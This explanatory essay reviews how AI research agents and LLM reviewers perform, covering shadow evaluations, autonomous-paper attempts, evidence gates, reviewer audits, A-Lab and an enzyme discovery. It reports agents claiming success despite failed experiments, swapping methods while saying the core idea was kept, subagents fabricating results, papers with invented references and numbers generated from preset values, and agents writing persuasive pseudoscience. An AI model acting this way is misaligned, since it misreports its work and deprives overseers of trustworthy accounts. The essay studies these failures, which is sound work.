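An agent can report every run, copy every number correctly and still draw a conclusion that its experiments don't support. Claude Opus 4.8 agents did this in the two projects that Kirgis and colleagues had the original papers' authors review, a kind of test they call a shadow evaluation. The papers were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The reviewers had already spent months on the same questions.

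Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and credit for renting graphics processors. One agent had to find out whether a language model's "personas" can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other had to design an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm was supposed to go off when new data made the model less accurate, and it had to work without access to the correct answers.

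David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the personas paper 2 out of 6, a rejection. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, a strong rejection. Both thought the agents' early hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own first approaches.

### Negative results from small experiments

The main fault was that when those hypotheses failed on small, hand-made or artificial datasets, the agents quickly dropped them and presented the failures as substantive findings.

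The TabPFN agent tried and rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours. It then spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that signals from inside the model could not provide the alarm. Nguyen called this inference "a huge leap" and a "proof by example". If one in five of the possible signals worked and the agent had picked six at random, all six would still fail about 26% of the time.

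Nguyen also wrote that, in his experience, the signals the agent tried don't work. The narrow result may therefore be right, but the general claim goes well beyond it.

The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It had set out to show that training a model on a trait would also change behaviour it had not been trained on. An early test found no such effect, so the agent dropped the claim and repeated the negative finding on larger models. Because the harmful behaviours in question are difficult to produce, Africa suspected that the finding was largely due to the small training texts, a problem that repeating the test on larger models wouldn't fix.

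An underpowered experiment is one that would probably miss a real effect. The odds formula used earlier for positive results has a counterpart for negative ones:

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{negative})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{negative})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{1-\text{power}}{1-\text{false-positive rate}}$$

A failed small test is a poor reason to abandon an idea, and an even poorer basis for a paper, because small tests often have low power. If a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true and the test has a false-positive rate of 5%, a negative result lowers that chance to 17% when the test has 80% power, but only to 46% when it has 20% power. Kirgis and colleagues did not calculate the power of the agents' experiments.

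### Criticism answered with caveats

The agents received repeated warnings about problems in their drafts. Each could send its draft to another AI agent, which saw only the PDF and a NeurIPS review form. Over fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made.

| Paper | Human reviewer's criticism | Agent's own final review |
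|---|---|---|
| Personas | The five traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make for the easiest possible case |
| Personas | Scoring a trait by counting typical words is weak and perhaps circular | It is unclear how a fixed word list measures verbosity rather than topic |
| TabPFN | A few failed signals can't show that none exists | The failure of six hand-designed statistics doesn't rule out an advantage |
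| TabPFN | The proposed method repeats earlier work | The method is off-the-shelf, and the result largely confirms an existing belief |

The agents ran some of the additional experiments requested in the reviews. But when a review criticized the basic design, they narrowed the claim or added a caveat, and neither agent started over with a new approach. They had the means to do so, since both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection from its own reviewer.

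The caveats were honest, and Nguyen praised how thoroughly the TabPFN paper documented its limitations. But the caveats did not improve the experiments, and they made the papers harder to read. Africa found the prose hedged "often to the point of obscuring what was actually done and found". A paper can therefore overclaim in its main conclusion even when it hedges nearly every sentence.

The agents also gave too much weight to the one favourable opinion. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports even though the other reviews were much more negative.

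Both papers in the experiment deserved rejection, so the result can't establish that AI reviewers can already recognise bad research or that agents only need to listen to them. A reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer came close to that in the test by Beel and colleagues, where it rejected nine of ten human papers.

### Objections and a repeat run

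Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at such work. Before the experiment, the median estimate among twelve of the study's collaborators was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that estimate were right, there would be a 49% chance of both papers failing.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. This may have affected their judgment. Africa complained that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", in a side comment he said he would leave out of a real review. But his criticisms of the hand-picked traits and circular measure don't depend on preferring his own approach, and the agent's reviewer made similar criticisms without having seen the human paper.

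Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They released the reviews and survey answers, along with the logs for the paper that is now public, so others can check their interpretation.

Other objections concern the setup. The instructions required a paper and gave the agents no option to report that the project had failed, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results. A software bug also forced five session restarts in one run and fourteen in the other, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. The two papers had similar faults despite the different number of restarts, so the bug is probably not the main cause.

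The researchers repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, Codex, to check whether the failures were specific to one model. Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. Like the first agent, it ran underpowered experiments, made no new contribution and reported a negative finding. Its one improvement was finding a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

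This makes it less likely that Opus 4.8 or its software caused the problem. But the evidence is a single run on one of the two questions, with nearly the same instructions, and Kirgis and colleagues report no grades for it from the original authors.

### Four attempts at an autonomous paper

The agents in the shadow evaluations were, if anything, too quick to accept failure. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes the opposite tendency in four attempts to produce machine learning papers with little human help. Six agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the stages from idea to paper outline, while Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, ran the experiments and wrote the text. Three attempts failed, and a conference accepted the paper from the fourth.

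One failed project was meant to combine a learned simulation of an unpredictable environment with a search through possible plans. After an hour, training had completed less than 1% of its steps. Claude Code replaced the search with a simpler standard method and reported that this preserved the project's core idea. In another project, the program passed zeros to the model instead of the rewards it was supposed to learn from. The baseline method then performed 95% below published results, which made any comparison with it meaningless.

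Trehan and Chopra write that the models "consistently reported success despite clear failures". When writing papers, Claude Code described its work as "the first ever paper" in a field or claimed "seminal contributions", whatever the results were. Early drafts of the accepted paper also stressed the positive and played down statistically insignificant results and faulty outputs. People had to notice these problems and tone down the claims.

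Their own cases are more mixed than "consistently" suggests. In the first failed project above, the agent that evaluated the results pointed out that the project's name no longer described its method, and in the second, it judged the experiment invalid. Elsewhere, Trehan and Chopra traced the excessive optimism to evaluations based on summaries written during the experiments instead of the raw logs. An agent that reads only an optimistic summary is unlikely to discover that the experiment failed.

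The accepted paper was about detecting jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to break its safety rules. The original idea was that a chatbot's answers to such prompts would vary more in meaning than its answers to other prompts. A detection method based on this idea missed 85% to 98% of the harmful cases, so an agent turned the project into a study of why the method failed. That was a better response than either shadow evaluation agent managed, but it made some of the results harder to interpret. One of the revised hypotheses predicted that the method would do worse than simple alternatives on the same benchmark where it had just failed, so confirming it provided little new evidence. A prediction that the failure would recur on a second benchmark was a fairer test.

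The paper's title also says that "stronger alignment" can break this kind of detection, where alignment means training a model to behave safely. The hypothesis behind this claim compared a large model with smaller ones. Larger models aren't necessarily better aligned, so that comparison alone would not support the title.

### Training for agreeable answers as a possible cause

Trehan and Chopra suspect that the optimism comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of what people prefer. If people prefer agreeable and encouraging answers, the model might learn to interpret a failed experiment positively.

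This hypothesis is plausible, but the four attempts don't test it. Trehan and Chopra didn't compare a model before and after RLHF, and they recorded the faults they observed without counting how often each occurred. Their report also contains a rival explanation, the shortage of published failures, which could lead a model to write success stories even without RLHF. Bao and colleagues blamed the same shortage for the missing null hypotheses.

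The shadow evaluations count against the simplest version of the hypothesis. Opus 4.8 presumably had this kind of training too, yet its agents abandoned their more marketable claims in favour of negative results. Seven of the collaborators predicted selective reporting or similar statistical tricks, but Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to make a result more convincing. The main agent delegated some of the work to subagents, which made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case.

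But the agents in that study faced a critical reviewer, and giving in to criticism is also a way of being agreeable. A model that tries to please might exaggerate its claims to a hopeful user and weaken them when a reviewer is harsh. Because the hypothesis can explain both results, it is hard to refute with examples like these.

Instructions also matter. In the missing-data tests by Yang and colleagues, agents were much more open about having made up data once the researchers removed the pressure to finish, even though the models' training was the same. To test the RLHF explanation directly, researchers could give identical logs of failed experiments to versions of one model from before and after RLHF, then compare the reports they write.

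### Right results with wrong explanations

A result can be correct even when the explanation for it is wrong. Eulig calls this "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism" and studied it with a simulated light detector buried in ice. Muons and electrons passing nearby produce flashes of light, and agents had to find out whether the photons' arrival times reveal if a muon or an electron passed.

A muon travels in a straight line and emits light at a fixed angle, so only a short stretch of its path shines directly at the detector. That light arrives first, in a sharp burst. Scattered light and light from secondary particles trickles in later. An electron quickly sets off a compact shower of particles, whose light spreads over about ten nanoseconds. One measure that works is the share of photons that arrive within a short time $W$ of the first:

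$$f_{\text{early}}(W) = \frac{\text{number of photons with } t_i - t_{\text{first}} < W}{\text{number of photons in the event}}$$

Here $t_i$ is the arrival time of photon $i$, and the best window is about one nanosecond. At a distance of 10 metres, the share averages 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. At 25 metres, only about four photons arrive per event, which is too few for one of the agents' runs to give a reliable estimate.

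Five agents running Claude Opus 4.6 received the question without any hint about what to measure. None settled on a measure that worked across all distances. Three realised that early light matters, but they defined "early" as the first 20% to 25% of each event's own time span. By that definition, electrons had the higher share of early light at 10 metres, 0.92 against 0.69. The agents explained this by saying that the electron's compact shower concentrates its light at the leading edge, which is the reverse of what happens.

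Their measure mostly reflected the number of photons. A typical electron event had 114 photons and a typical muon event had 14, and the more photons there are, the more likely it is that one arrives very late. Suppose most of the light arrives within ten nanoseconds. If one late photon stretches an electron event to 80 nanoseconds, the first quarter lasts 20 nanoseconds and includes nearly all the light. If a muon event ends after 20 nanoseconds, its first quarter lasts only five and misses much of the light. At 25 metres, where both particles produce about four photons, the difference disappeared.

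The separation at 10 metres was real, and all three agents would have passed a test at that distance alone. They also said that their measures worked only over a limited range. But they got the reason wrong, and someone who relied on their explanation to design another detector would look for the wrong signal.

Eulig is a little harsh in describing these agents as contradicting their own data. The contradiction appeared only when Eulig calculated the one-nanosecond share from the agents' saved simulations, which none of the agents had done. One agent's statement that electrons have "a higher early fraction" is true under its own definition. The agents' mistake was to treat a higher early fraction as evidence about the leading edge without checking.

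In a clearer case, the prompt for a different version of the task included a false claim that electrons have more early light. All five agents that received it rejected the claim after looking at their data, which is further evidence against a simple tendency to agree. But one of the five then tested a claim of its own less carefully. It chose a different measure, the overall spread of arrival times, and argued that a muon's geometry alone produces a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at 10 metres and 6.52 for electrons.

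Across all versions of the task, Eulig found that the models got a correct result but explained it wrongly in four of 20 runs with Opus 4.6 and three of eight runs with two Gemini models. These rates understate the problem, because in seven of the 28 runs the model didn't explain its final measure, and in another seven the prompt supplied the right measure and the physics behind it. In seven of the remaining 14 runs, the model explained a correct result wrongly.

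A five-step procedure that made agents write a section called "What could be wrong" did not reliably help. Both Gemini runs that followed it gave a wrong explanation. None of the five Opus runs did, but four of them had abandoned arrival times and offered no mechanism for what they chose instead.

Eulig proposes a simple check in which the auditor uses the agent's explanation to predict the result in a setting the agent didn't use as support, such as another distance, and sees whether the prediction holds. An explanation that passes may still be wrong. The check exposed four of the seven wrong explanations. For the other three, Eulig had to recalculate the known correct measure, which wouldn't be possible for a real discovery. Eulig also devised both checks after classifying the runs, so catching all seven doesn't show how well the checks would work on new runs.

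The study covers one simulated problem, and a single person classified the runs. It shows that the failure occurs in two model families, but not how common it is in other kinds of research.

### What EviBound's gates check

EviBound is a system that blocks a result from being reported unless the files behind it exist. In *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, Chen (2025) tested it on eight computing tasks lasting two to eight minutes each. Without EviBound, agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet claimed success on all eight, even though their prompts told them to reflect on and criticise their own work. None of these claims had evidence that a program could verify.

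EviBound adds two checks. Before an agent runs anything, it must write a "contract" stating which files and measurements will prove success, and three other agents must approve it. Afterwards, a program queries MLflow, a tool that records experiments, to confirm that the run exists and finished and that the promised files are there. If the contract requires particular measurements, the program also confirms that they fall within the agreed range. With both checks, seven of the eight tasks passed. The first check blocked the other task because its contract contained placeholder text. The eight tasks took 26 minutes instead of 24.

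The improvement from zero to seven is less dramatic than it looks. Recording runs in MLflow was optional for the agents without gates, so some may have done the work without recording it. Their claims were unsupported, but not necessarily false. Chen also ran each version only once, arguing that this is enough because a recorded run either exists or doesn't. That is true, but an agent might behave differently if tested again.

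Chen concludes that both gates are necessary, since two of the eight tasks failed with the verification gate alone. But the gate blocked the claim in both cases, so neither claim would have reached a report. The approval gate mainly saved time by catching bad contracts earlier. It may also have blocked a valid result, because the task it stopped had passed with the verification gate alone. The paper is also inconsistent about details. It gives the number of tasks verified by the single gate as five in one place and six in another, and describes one task first as loading a set of captioned photographs and later as training a model on handwritten digits.

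An agent can also pass a task by promising less. In one task, the agent proposed eight measurements, three of which its program didn't make. The approval gate rejected the contract, the agent cut the list to five, and the task passed. Cutting the list was reasonable in this case, but the system also sends a task back for "contract refinement" when a measurement falls outside the agreed range. Unless someone checks the revision, an agent could turn a failed experiment into a success by widening the range.

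Gates like these would catch an agent that reports an experiment it never ran, but not the wrong explanations in the muon study, because those simulations had finished and saved their files. They also wouldn't stop the TabPFN paper, whose results the agent had made reproducible with a single script. Catching those errors requires testing the conclusion itself, and such tests are rare. Ding and colleagues classified nine of the systems in their survey as able to run the whole research loop on their own. Only one of the nine, built before LLM agents existed, had a validated outside check within the loop.

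## What reviewers can tell from the manuscript alone

Peer review is the first outside check on most papers, and reviewers usually judge a paper by its manuscript. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared reviews of the same agent-written papers by reviewers with and without access to the papers' underlying files.

### ResearchArena

The ResearchArena test gave three coding agents a computer science topic and brief guidelines, then left the research to them. The agents were Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), Codex (GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (K2.5). Each wrote three papers on each of 13 topics, 117 papers in total, at about $9 per paper.

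The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended early drafts in the shadow evaluations, read only the manuscripts and scored them from 0 to 10. It also scored 200 human submissions to ICLR 2025, half of which the conference had accepted. Next, the three agents reviewed all 117 papers with read-only access to the code, logs and result files. Finally, two of the researchers examined each paper alongside its files. They checked numbers and references but gave no scores, so the automated ratings of these papers cannot be compared with human ones.

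| Papers | Average score, manuscript only | Recommended for acceptance, manuscript only | Average score, with files | Paper contradicts files | Invented or incorrect references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025, accepted | 5.59 | 76% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| ICLR 2025, rejected | 5.34 | 52% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 41% | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
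| Codex | 4.93 | 13% | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 5% | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

At ICLR's acceptance rate of about 32%, an average submission would score 5.42 from the manuscript-only tool. The average for Claude Code's papers, 5.45, looks similar mainly because the tool hardly separated strong papers from weak ones. It scored accepted ICLR papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, while ICLR's human reviewers scored them 1.52 points higher. If the scores follow a bell curve, the tool would rate a random accepted paper above a random rejected one only about 60% of the time. The margin of error on Claude Code's average runs from about 5.2 to 5.7, which includes the averages for both accepted and rejected ICLR papers.

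The tool's written recommendations were less favourable. Zhang and colleagues labelled each one as an acceptance or a rejection. By that count, the tool recommended accepting 41% of Claude Code's papers, compared with about 60% of a typical mix of ICLR submissions.

Scores fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points when reviewers could see the files, but the files may not have caused the drop, because the reviewers and the scoring instructions changed too. The reviewers also varied greatly in strictness, with Codex giving an average score of 2.9 and Kimi Code 5.7. If Kimi Code had been the only reviewer, all three agents would have scored higher with the files than without them.

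The individual papers are better evidence. The manuscript-only tool gave a score of 5.3 to a Kimi Code paper on privacy in compressed models. All three reviewers with access to the files gave it 0, the form's score for work that is trivial, wrong or fabricated. The researchers found that the program behind another Kimi Code paper generated its "results" by adding random variation to numbers typed into the code.

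Reviewers who have the files may not use them well. One Claude Code paper claimed tests on 87 benchmark programs, but its files supported only 20. Reviewers with the files still gave it an average score of 5.33, barely below the 5.6 it received on the manuscript alone.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers reaches the standard of a leading conference. On their review form, acceptance requires an 8, and the best paper averaged 6. But they didn't put any human-written papers through the same review, so nobody knows how many accepted ICLR papers would have reached 8. The human audit is firmer evidence because it checks whether numbers match the result files, a question with a definite answer.

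### Audits of LLM reviewers

*Agent Laboratory* (2025), which describes a system that writes papers, compared LLM and human reviewers more directly. The LLM reviewer gave papers written with GPT-4o an average of 6.2 out of 10, while human reviewers gave the system's papers about 3.8. The average clarity score was 3.6 out of 4 from the LLM reviewer and 2.4 from the human reviewers.

LLMs inflate the scores of human-written papers too. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) includes 168 submissions to ICLR 2023 that human reviewers had rated at about 6. LLMs gave 95 of them an 8, and the average LLM score for all 168 was just under 7. The inflation was smaller for papers that human reviewers had rated 7 or higher.

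Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested in *LLM-REVal* whether LLM reviewers favour machine-written work. They took 100 human papers submitted to ICLR and had an agent write a paper from the keywords of each. Running experiments would have taken too long, so the agent predicted the results and wrote them up. An LLM reviewer still gave the machine-written papers a higher average score, 6.21 compared with 5.94 for the human papers. With a threshold of 6, it accepted 78% of the machine-written papers and 49% of the human ones.

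The researchers then showed people the 15 pairs in which the LLM reviewer had most strongly preferred the machine-written paper. People preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of their judgments and the machine-written one in 33.3%. Fifteen pairs are too few to establish that people prefer human-written papers, but the participants clearly didn't share the LLM's strong preference.

Style explains part of the bias. When Li and colleagues used an LLM to reword 40% of the text in human papers without changing the content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. That increase of 0.25 is nearly as large as the original gap of 0.28 between machine-written and human papers.

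Li and colleagues also argue that LLM reviewers penalise papers about risk, bias and other problems. Human-written papers with more negative words in their abstracts received lower scores, and a few were still below the threshold after five rounds of revision. This evidence is weaker because it is a correlation, and among machine-written papers, more negative words went with higher scores. ICLR's own reviewers had also given the papers that stayed below the threshold only about 5 out of 10, although the conference accepted one of them.

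Authors who admit the limits of their work may receive lower scores for it. *Are We There Yet?* (2024) found that LLM reviews matched the limitations authors declared 4.5 times more consistently than human reviews did. An LLM can therefore produce plausible criticism by repeating limitations the authors have already admitted. But both kinds of automated reviewer in ResearchArena gave credit for honest negative results, so candour doesn't always lower the score.

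LLM reviews can also be shallow. *Are We There Yet?* reports that papers cut down to their title, abstract and introduction could receive ratings similar to those of complete papers. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites an analysis of more than 125,000 paper-review pairs in which fully LLM-generated reviews gave ratings too tightly bunched to distinguish good papers from bad. Most of these audits tested models from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the errors may have changed since.

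### A conference for AI-written papers

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required an AI system to be the first author of every paper. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 253 complete submissions. Three LLMs reviewed each and scored it from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average score of at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the LLM reviews, and the organisers accepted 48.

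| LLM reviewer | Average score, all submissions | Average distance from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The organisers had tuned the three AI reviewers' instructions on ICLR papers to bring their scores closer to human ones, but the reviewers still disagreed widely. Gemini called one submission "a groundbreaking paper that is technically flawless, rigorously evaluated, and highly impactful". The human expert thought the authors had either left the experiments unfinished or reported only the positive results.

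Experts read only the papers that the LLMs rated highest, so the comparison probably makes the LLMs look more lenient than they would on a random sample. It also can't show how many good papers the LLMs missed among the other 174.

An automated check searched the web for every cited work and found at least one suspect reference in 56% of the submissions. Some of the suspect references may be real works that the search missed. Authors complained that the models invented references and overstated weak findings.

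Papers whose authors credited AI with at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but 14.9% of accepted papers. The organisers suggest that better work involved more human guidance. However, the difference could be chance because so few papers were accepted, and it relies on the authors' own estimates of the AI's share.

### How much human committees disagree

Human reviewers are also a noisy standard. NeurIPS ran a two-committee experiment in 2021 and a similar one in 2014, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* reports the results of both.

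| Measure | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed on acceptance | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but mostly on which papers to reject. They agreed much less on the best papers. In 2021, one committee chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates noise from ordinary ICLR reviews instead, and its simulation with three reviewers per paper closely matches the 2021 disagreement rate.

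Human authors can also be overconfident about their papers. In a 2021 survey, the median NeurIPS author gave their paper a 70% chance of acceptance, but the conference accepted about 26%.

This noise makes it misleading to report only acceptances. Suppose a developer submits ten AI-written papers, each as good as a typical paper that one committee has rejected. If a new committee accepts each with the 2021 probability of 14.9%, the chance of at least one acceptance is

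$$1 - (1 - 0.149)^{10} \approx 0.80$$

The developer could then truthfully announce that an AI-written paper had passed peer review at a leading conference. If the developer had submitted only one paper, its acceptance would be moderate evidence of quality. Papers that one committee has accepted pass a second committee 49.4% of the time, so acceptance multiplies the odds that a paper is of this better kind by $0.494/0.149 \approx 3.3$. If all ten papers were of the better kind, at least one would be accepted 99.9% of the time. The odds therefore rise by a factor of just $0.999/0.80 \approx 1.25$ for someone who knows that there were ten submissions but hears only that one was accepted.

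The 80% chance depends on how good the papers are. Many AI-written papers may be worse than the average NeurIPS rejection, which would lower it. Submitting them to workshops with high acceptance rates would raise it.

### Polished papers on unsound premises

A well-written paper can also defend a claim that no experiment could support. *PseudoBench* (2026) gave seven research agents 200 such claims, including one about inventing a perpetual motion machine, and told them to write a full research report supporting each one. The agents took about 3.5 to 14 minutes per report and openly refused at most 4% of the tasks.

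GPT-5.4, as the judge, scored the reports on a scale of 0 to 100. The agents averaged 80 to 90 for quality, which covers structure, method, presentation and citations, and 62 to 81 for persuasiveness. A human annotator who scored 100 of the reports largely agreed with the judge. But persuasiveness here is an estimate of how well a report makes the claim look scientific, and nobody tested whether the reports changed readers' minds.

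When the researchers switched Codex to a neutral prompt, its persuasiveness score fell from 74.2 to 19.7, and the share of reports that rejected or substantially weakened the claim rose from 7% to 48.5%. The quality score only fell from 90.0 to 89.1, so how professional a report looked was almost no guide to whether it was promoting the false claim.

*PseudoBench* gives the best agent only 27.4 out of 100 for resistance to pseudoscience, but this measure is harsh. Resistance is 100 minus the average of three scores: quality, persuasiveness and faithfulness to the original claim. A refutation that earned full marks for quality would therefore lose a third of the available resistance points.

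### Faults in the text and faults in the work

A careful reader can catch many faults from the manuscript alone. At Agents4Science, one LLM reviewer noticed that a paper's text and table gave different values for the same statistic, 0.0148 and 0.005. In another paper, all three LLM reviewers noticed that the abstract contradicted the body, including on which gene was the best predictor. A human expert and an LLM both pointed out that a transport study covered only two overlapping lines outside peak hours.

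Other faults require a literature search, the research files or new experiments.

| Fault | Example | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory numbers | Text and table disagree | Manuscript |
| Evidence too narrow for the claim | A broad conclusion from one small dataset | Manuscript |
| Impossible premise | A perpetual motion machine | Manuscript and knowledge of physics |
| Invented reference | A cited paper that doesn't exist | Literature search |
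| Missing earlier work | No mention of a nearly identical study | Literature search |
| Experiments that never ran | 87 benchmarks claimed, 20 supported | Logs and result files |
| Invented measurements | Results generated from preset numbers | Code |
| Selective reporting | The best of many runs presented alone | Record of every run |
| A chance result | An improvement that disappears on new data | Repeat of the work |

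A reader may suspect the last five faults from the text, as the expert at Agents4Science did, but can't confirm them. Papers also leave out much of what a checker needs. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) points out that authors drop failed experiments and rejected hypotheses to tell a neat story, and seldom describe their methods in enough detail for others to carry them out. It proposes publishing a package that includes the code, raw outputs and a record of the dead ends.

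Even reproducibility is hard to judge from the paper alone. *ARA* (2026) tested an AI system that tries to do this, and it was about 61% accurate on each of three collections of papers. Agreement was lower for methods and experiments, where missing steps often show up only when someone tries a full replication.

Ding and colleagues rank the ways of checking a claim by strength. Formal proof checkers come first, then programs that test the result and physical experiments, with human judgment and a model's opinion near the bottom. But a poorly designed test can miss faults, whatever its type. Rerunning the code of the AI Scientist's workshop paper would reproduce the overlap between training and test data, and probably much the same results. To find the overlap, someone has to read the code or test the method on new examples.

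## Two disputed discoveries, in materials and in enzymes

In chemistry and biology, some of the evidence for a discovery is physical, such as a powder or an infected cell, and anyone checking the discovery may have to measure that evidence as well as read about it. Specialists soon disputed two prominent claims of this kind, one about materials in 2023 and one about enzymes in 2026. In both cases, much of the argument was about whether the finding was new.

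### A-Lab's 41 compounds

A team led by Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder developed A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, in collaboration with researchers from Google DeepMind. Robots carry out its experiments, and machine learning tools plan them and interpret the results. In *Nature* in November 2023, the team reported that A-Lab had worked independently for 17 days, running 21 experiments a day, and had produced 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted. Chemistry World covered this claim and the dispute that followed.

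Each experiment produces a powder, and someone has to find out what it contains. The standard method is X-ray diffraction. Atoms in a crystal form layers at regular distances, and X-rays reflected from successive layers reinforce one another only at certain angles, which follow Bragg's law:

$$n\lambda = 2d\sin\theta$$

Here $d$ is the distance between layers, $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the X-rays, $n$ is a whole number, and $\theta$ is the angle between the beam and the layers. With a common X-ray source, whose wavelength is 1.54 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), layers 2.0 ångströms apart produce a peak at 22.6°. A crystal contains many sets of layers, so its pattern has many peaks, and chemists use the whole pattern to identify the crystal.

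To match a fingerprint to a compound, chemists use Rietveld refinement. They propose a structure, calculate the pattern it should produce, and adjust its details to make this sum as small as possible:

$$S = \sum_i w_i\,\bigl(y_i^{\text{measured}} - y_i^{\text{calculated}}\bigr)^2$$

The $y_i$ are the X-ray intensities at each angle, and the weights $w_i$ give more influence to the more precise measurements. For a mixture, the refinement also estimates how much of each compound is present. But the refinement can only fit structures that someone proposes, and a wrong structure can fit fairly well if its layers have nearly the same spacing as those in the right one. An experienced chemist knows to try the alternatives, but A-Lab left this work to AI.

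### Ordered versions of disordered compounds

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, criticised the paper on X soon after it appeared. He and others, including Leslie Schoop of Princeton University, posted a fuller analysis as a preprint in 2024. They concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

Their main objection concerned compositional disorder. In an ordered crystal with two metals, each metal has its own positions, while in a disordered crystal the two metals are scattered at random over the same regular set of positions. Ordered crystals are much easier to calculate, and all the structures the A-Lab team calculated were ordered. According to Palgrave, two thirds of the predicted compounds were just ordered versions of compounds that chemists already knew in disordered form.

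X-ray diffraction can often distinguish an ordered crystal from a disordered one. Suppose metals A and B alternate in layers 2.0 ångströms apart. The ordered crystal repeats only every 4.0 ångströms, which adds a peak at 11.1°. In the disordered crystal every layer is the same on average, so that peak is missing. But if A and B have similar numbers of electrons, they scatter X-rays almost equally, and the extra peak may be too weak to see. The remaining peaks would then fit both versions. If chemists already know the disordered compound, a claim to have made a new, ordered one needs evidence of the order.

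Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, makes a similar point. Many of A-Lab's products had identical diffraction patterns because they were variants of one compound in which some atoms had replaced others. The AI didn't account for these substitutions and classified each new composition as a new compound.

Palgrave and Schoop also found the refinements poor, at the level of a complete novice in Palgrave's words, and said this had caused some compounds to be misidentified. Their conclusion that A-Lab discovered nothing also depends on this criticism, because their objection about disorder applies to only two thirds of the predictions.

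Ceder had replied to Palgrave's posts on LinkedIn in December 2023, before the preprint. He supplied more data that he believed confirmed the compounds. He accepted that a human could do better refinements, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. This is a reasonable defence of the robotics, and Latturner also thought the approach deserved publication in a leading journal. It is a weaker defence of the claim to 41 new compounds, because a laboratory can make its intended compounds even if they are not new.

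The 71% success rate could not have revealed the problem, because the system could count a known disordered compound as a success. The team had calculated only ordered structures, and the AI that checked the powders didn't account for disorder either.

### Anthropic's search for reverse transcriptases

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*. CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists have turned into the best-known tool for editing genes. The accompanying preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how agents searched for unusual reverse transcriptases, the enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Cells normally copy DNA into RNA.

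The database held 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. About 950 agents worked through it in 21 hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Uncovers CRISPR Like Previously Unknown Enzyme System Hidden in Bacteriophages*. The agents identified more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out 3,500 candidate systems, and chose 20 of those for detailed analysis. One agent found a repeating stretch of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking reverse transcriptase in jumbo phages, which are unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic named the enzymes array-associated reverse transcriptases (ART).

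Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, claimed that the repeating pattern exists, that the system is new, that the AI found it with little direction, and that the system might edit genes. The evidence for the pattern is much better than the evidence for gene editing.

### The repeating pattern

SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* reports that a short motif recurs 3 to 21 times, with gaps of 120 to 220 DNA letters. The sequences come from public databases, so anyone can count the repeats.

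A search this large will turn up some repeats by chance. Suppose that the agents inspect $M$ stretches of random DNA, each $L$ letters long. The expected number of times that a motif of $m$ letters appears in $k$ exact copies within one stretch is about

$$E = M\binom{L}{k}\,4^{-m(k-1)}$$

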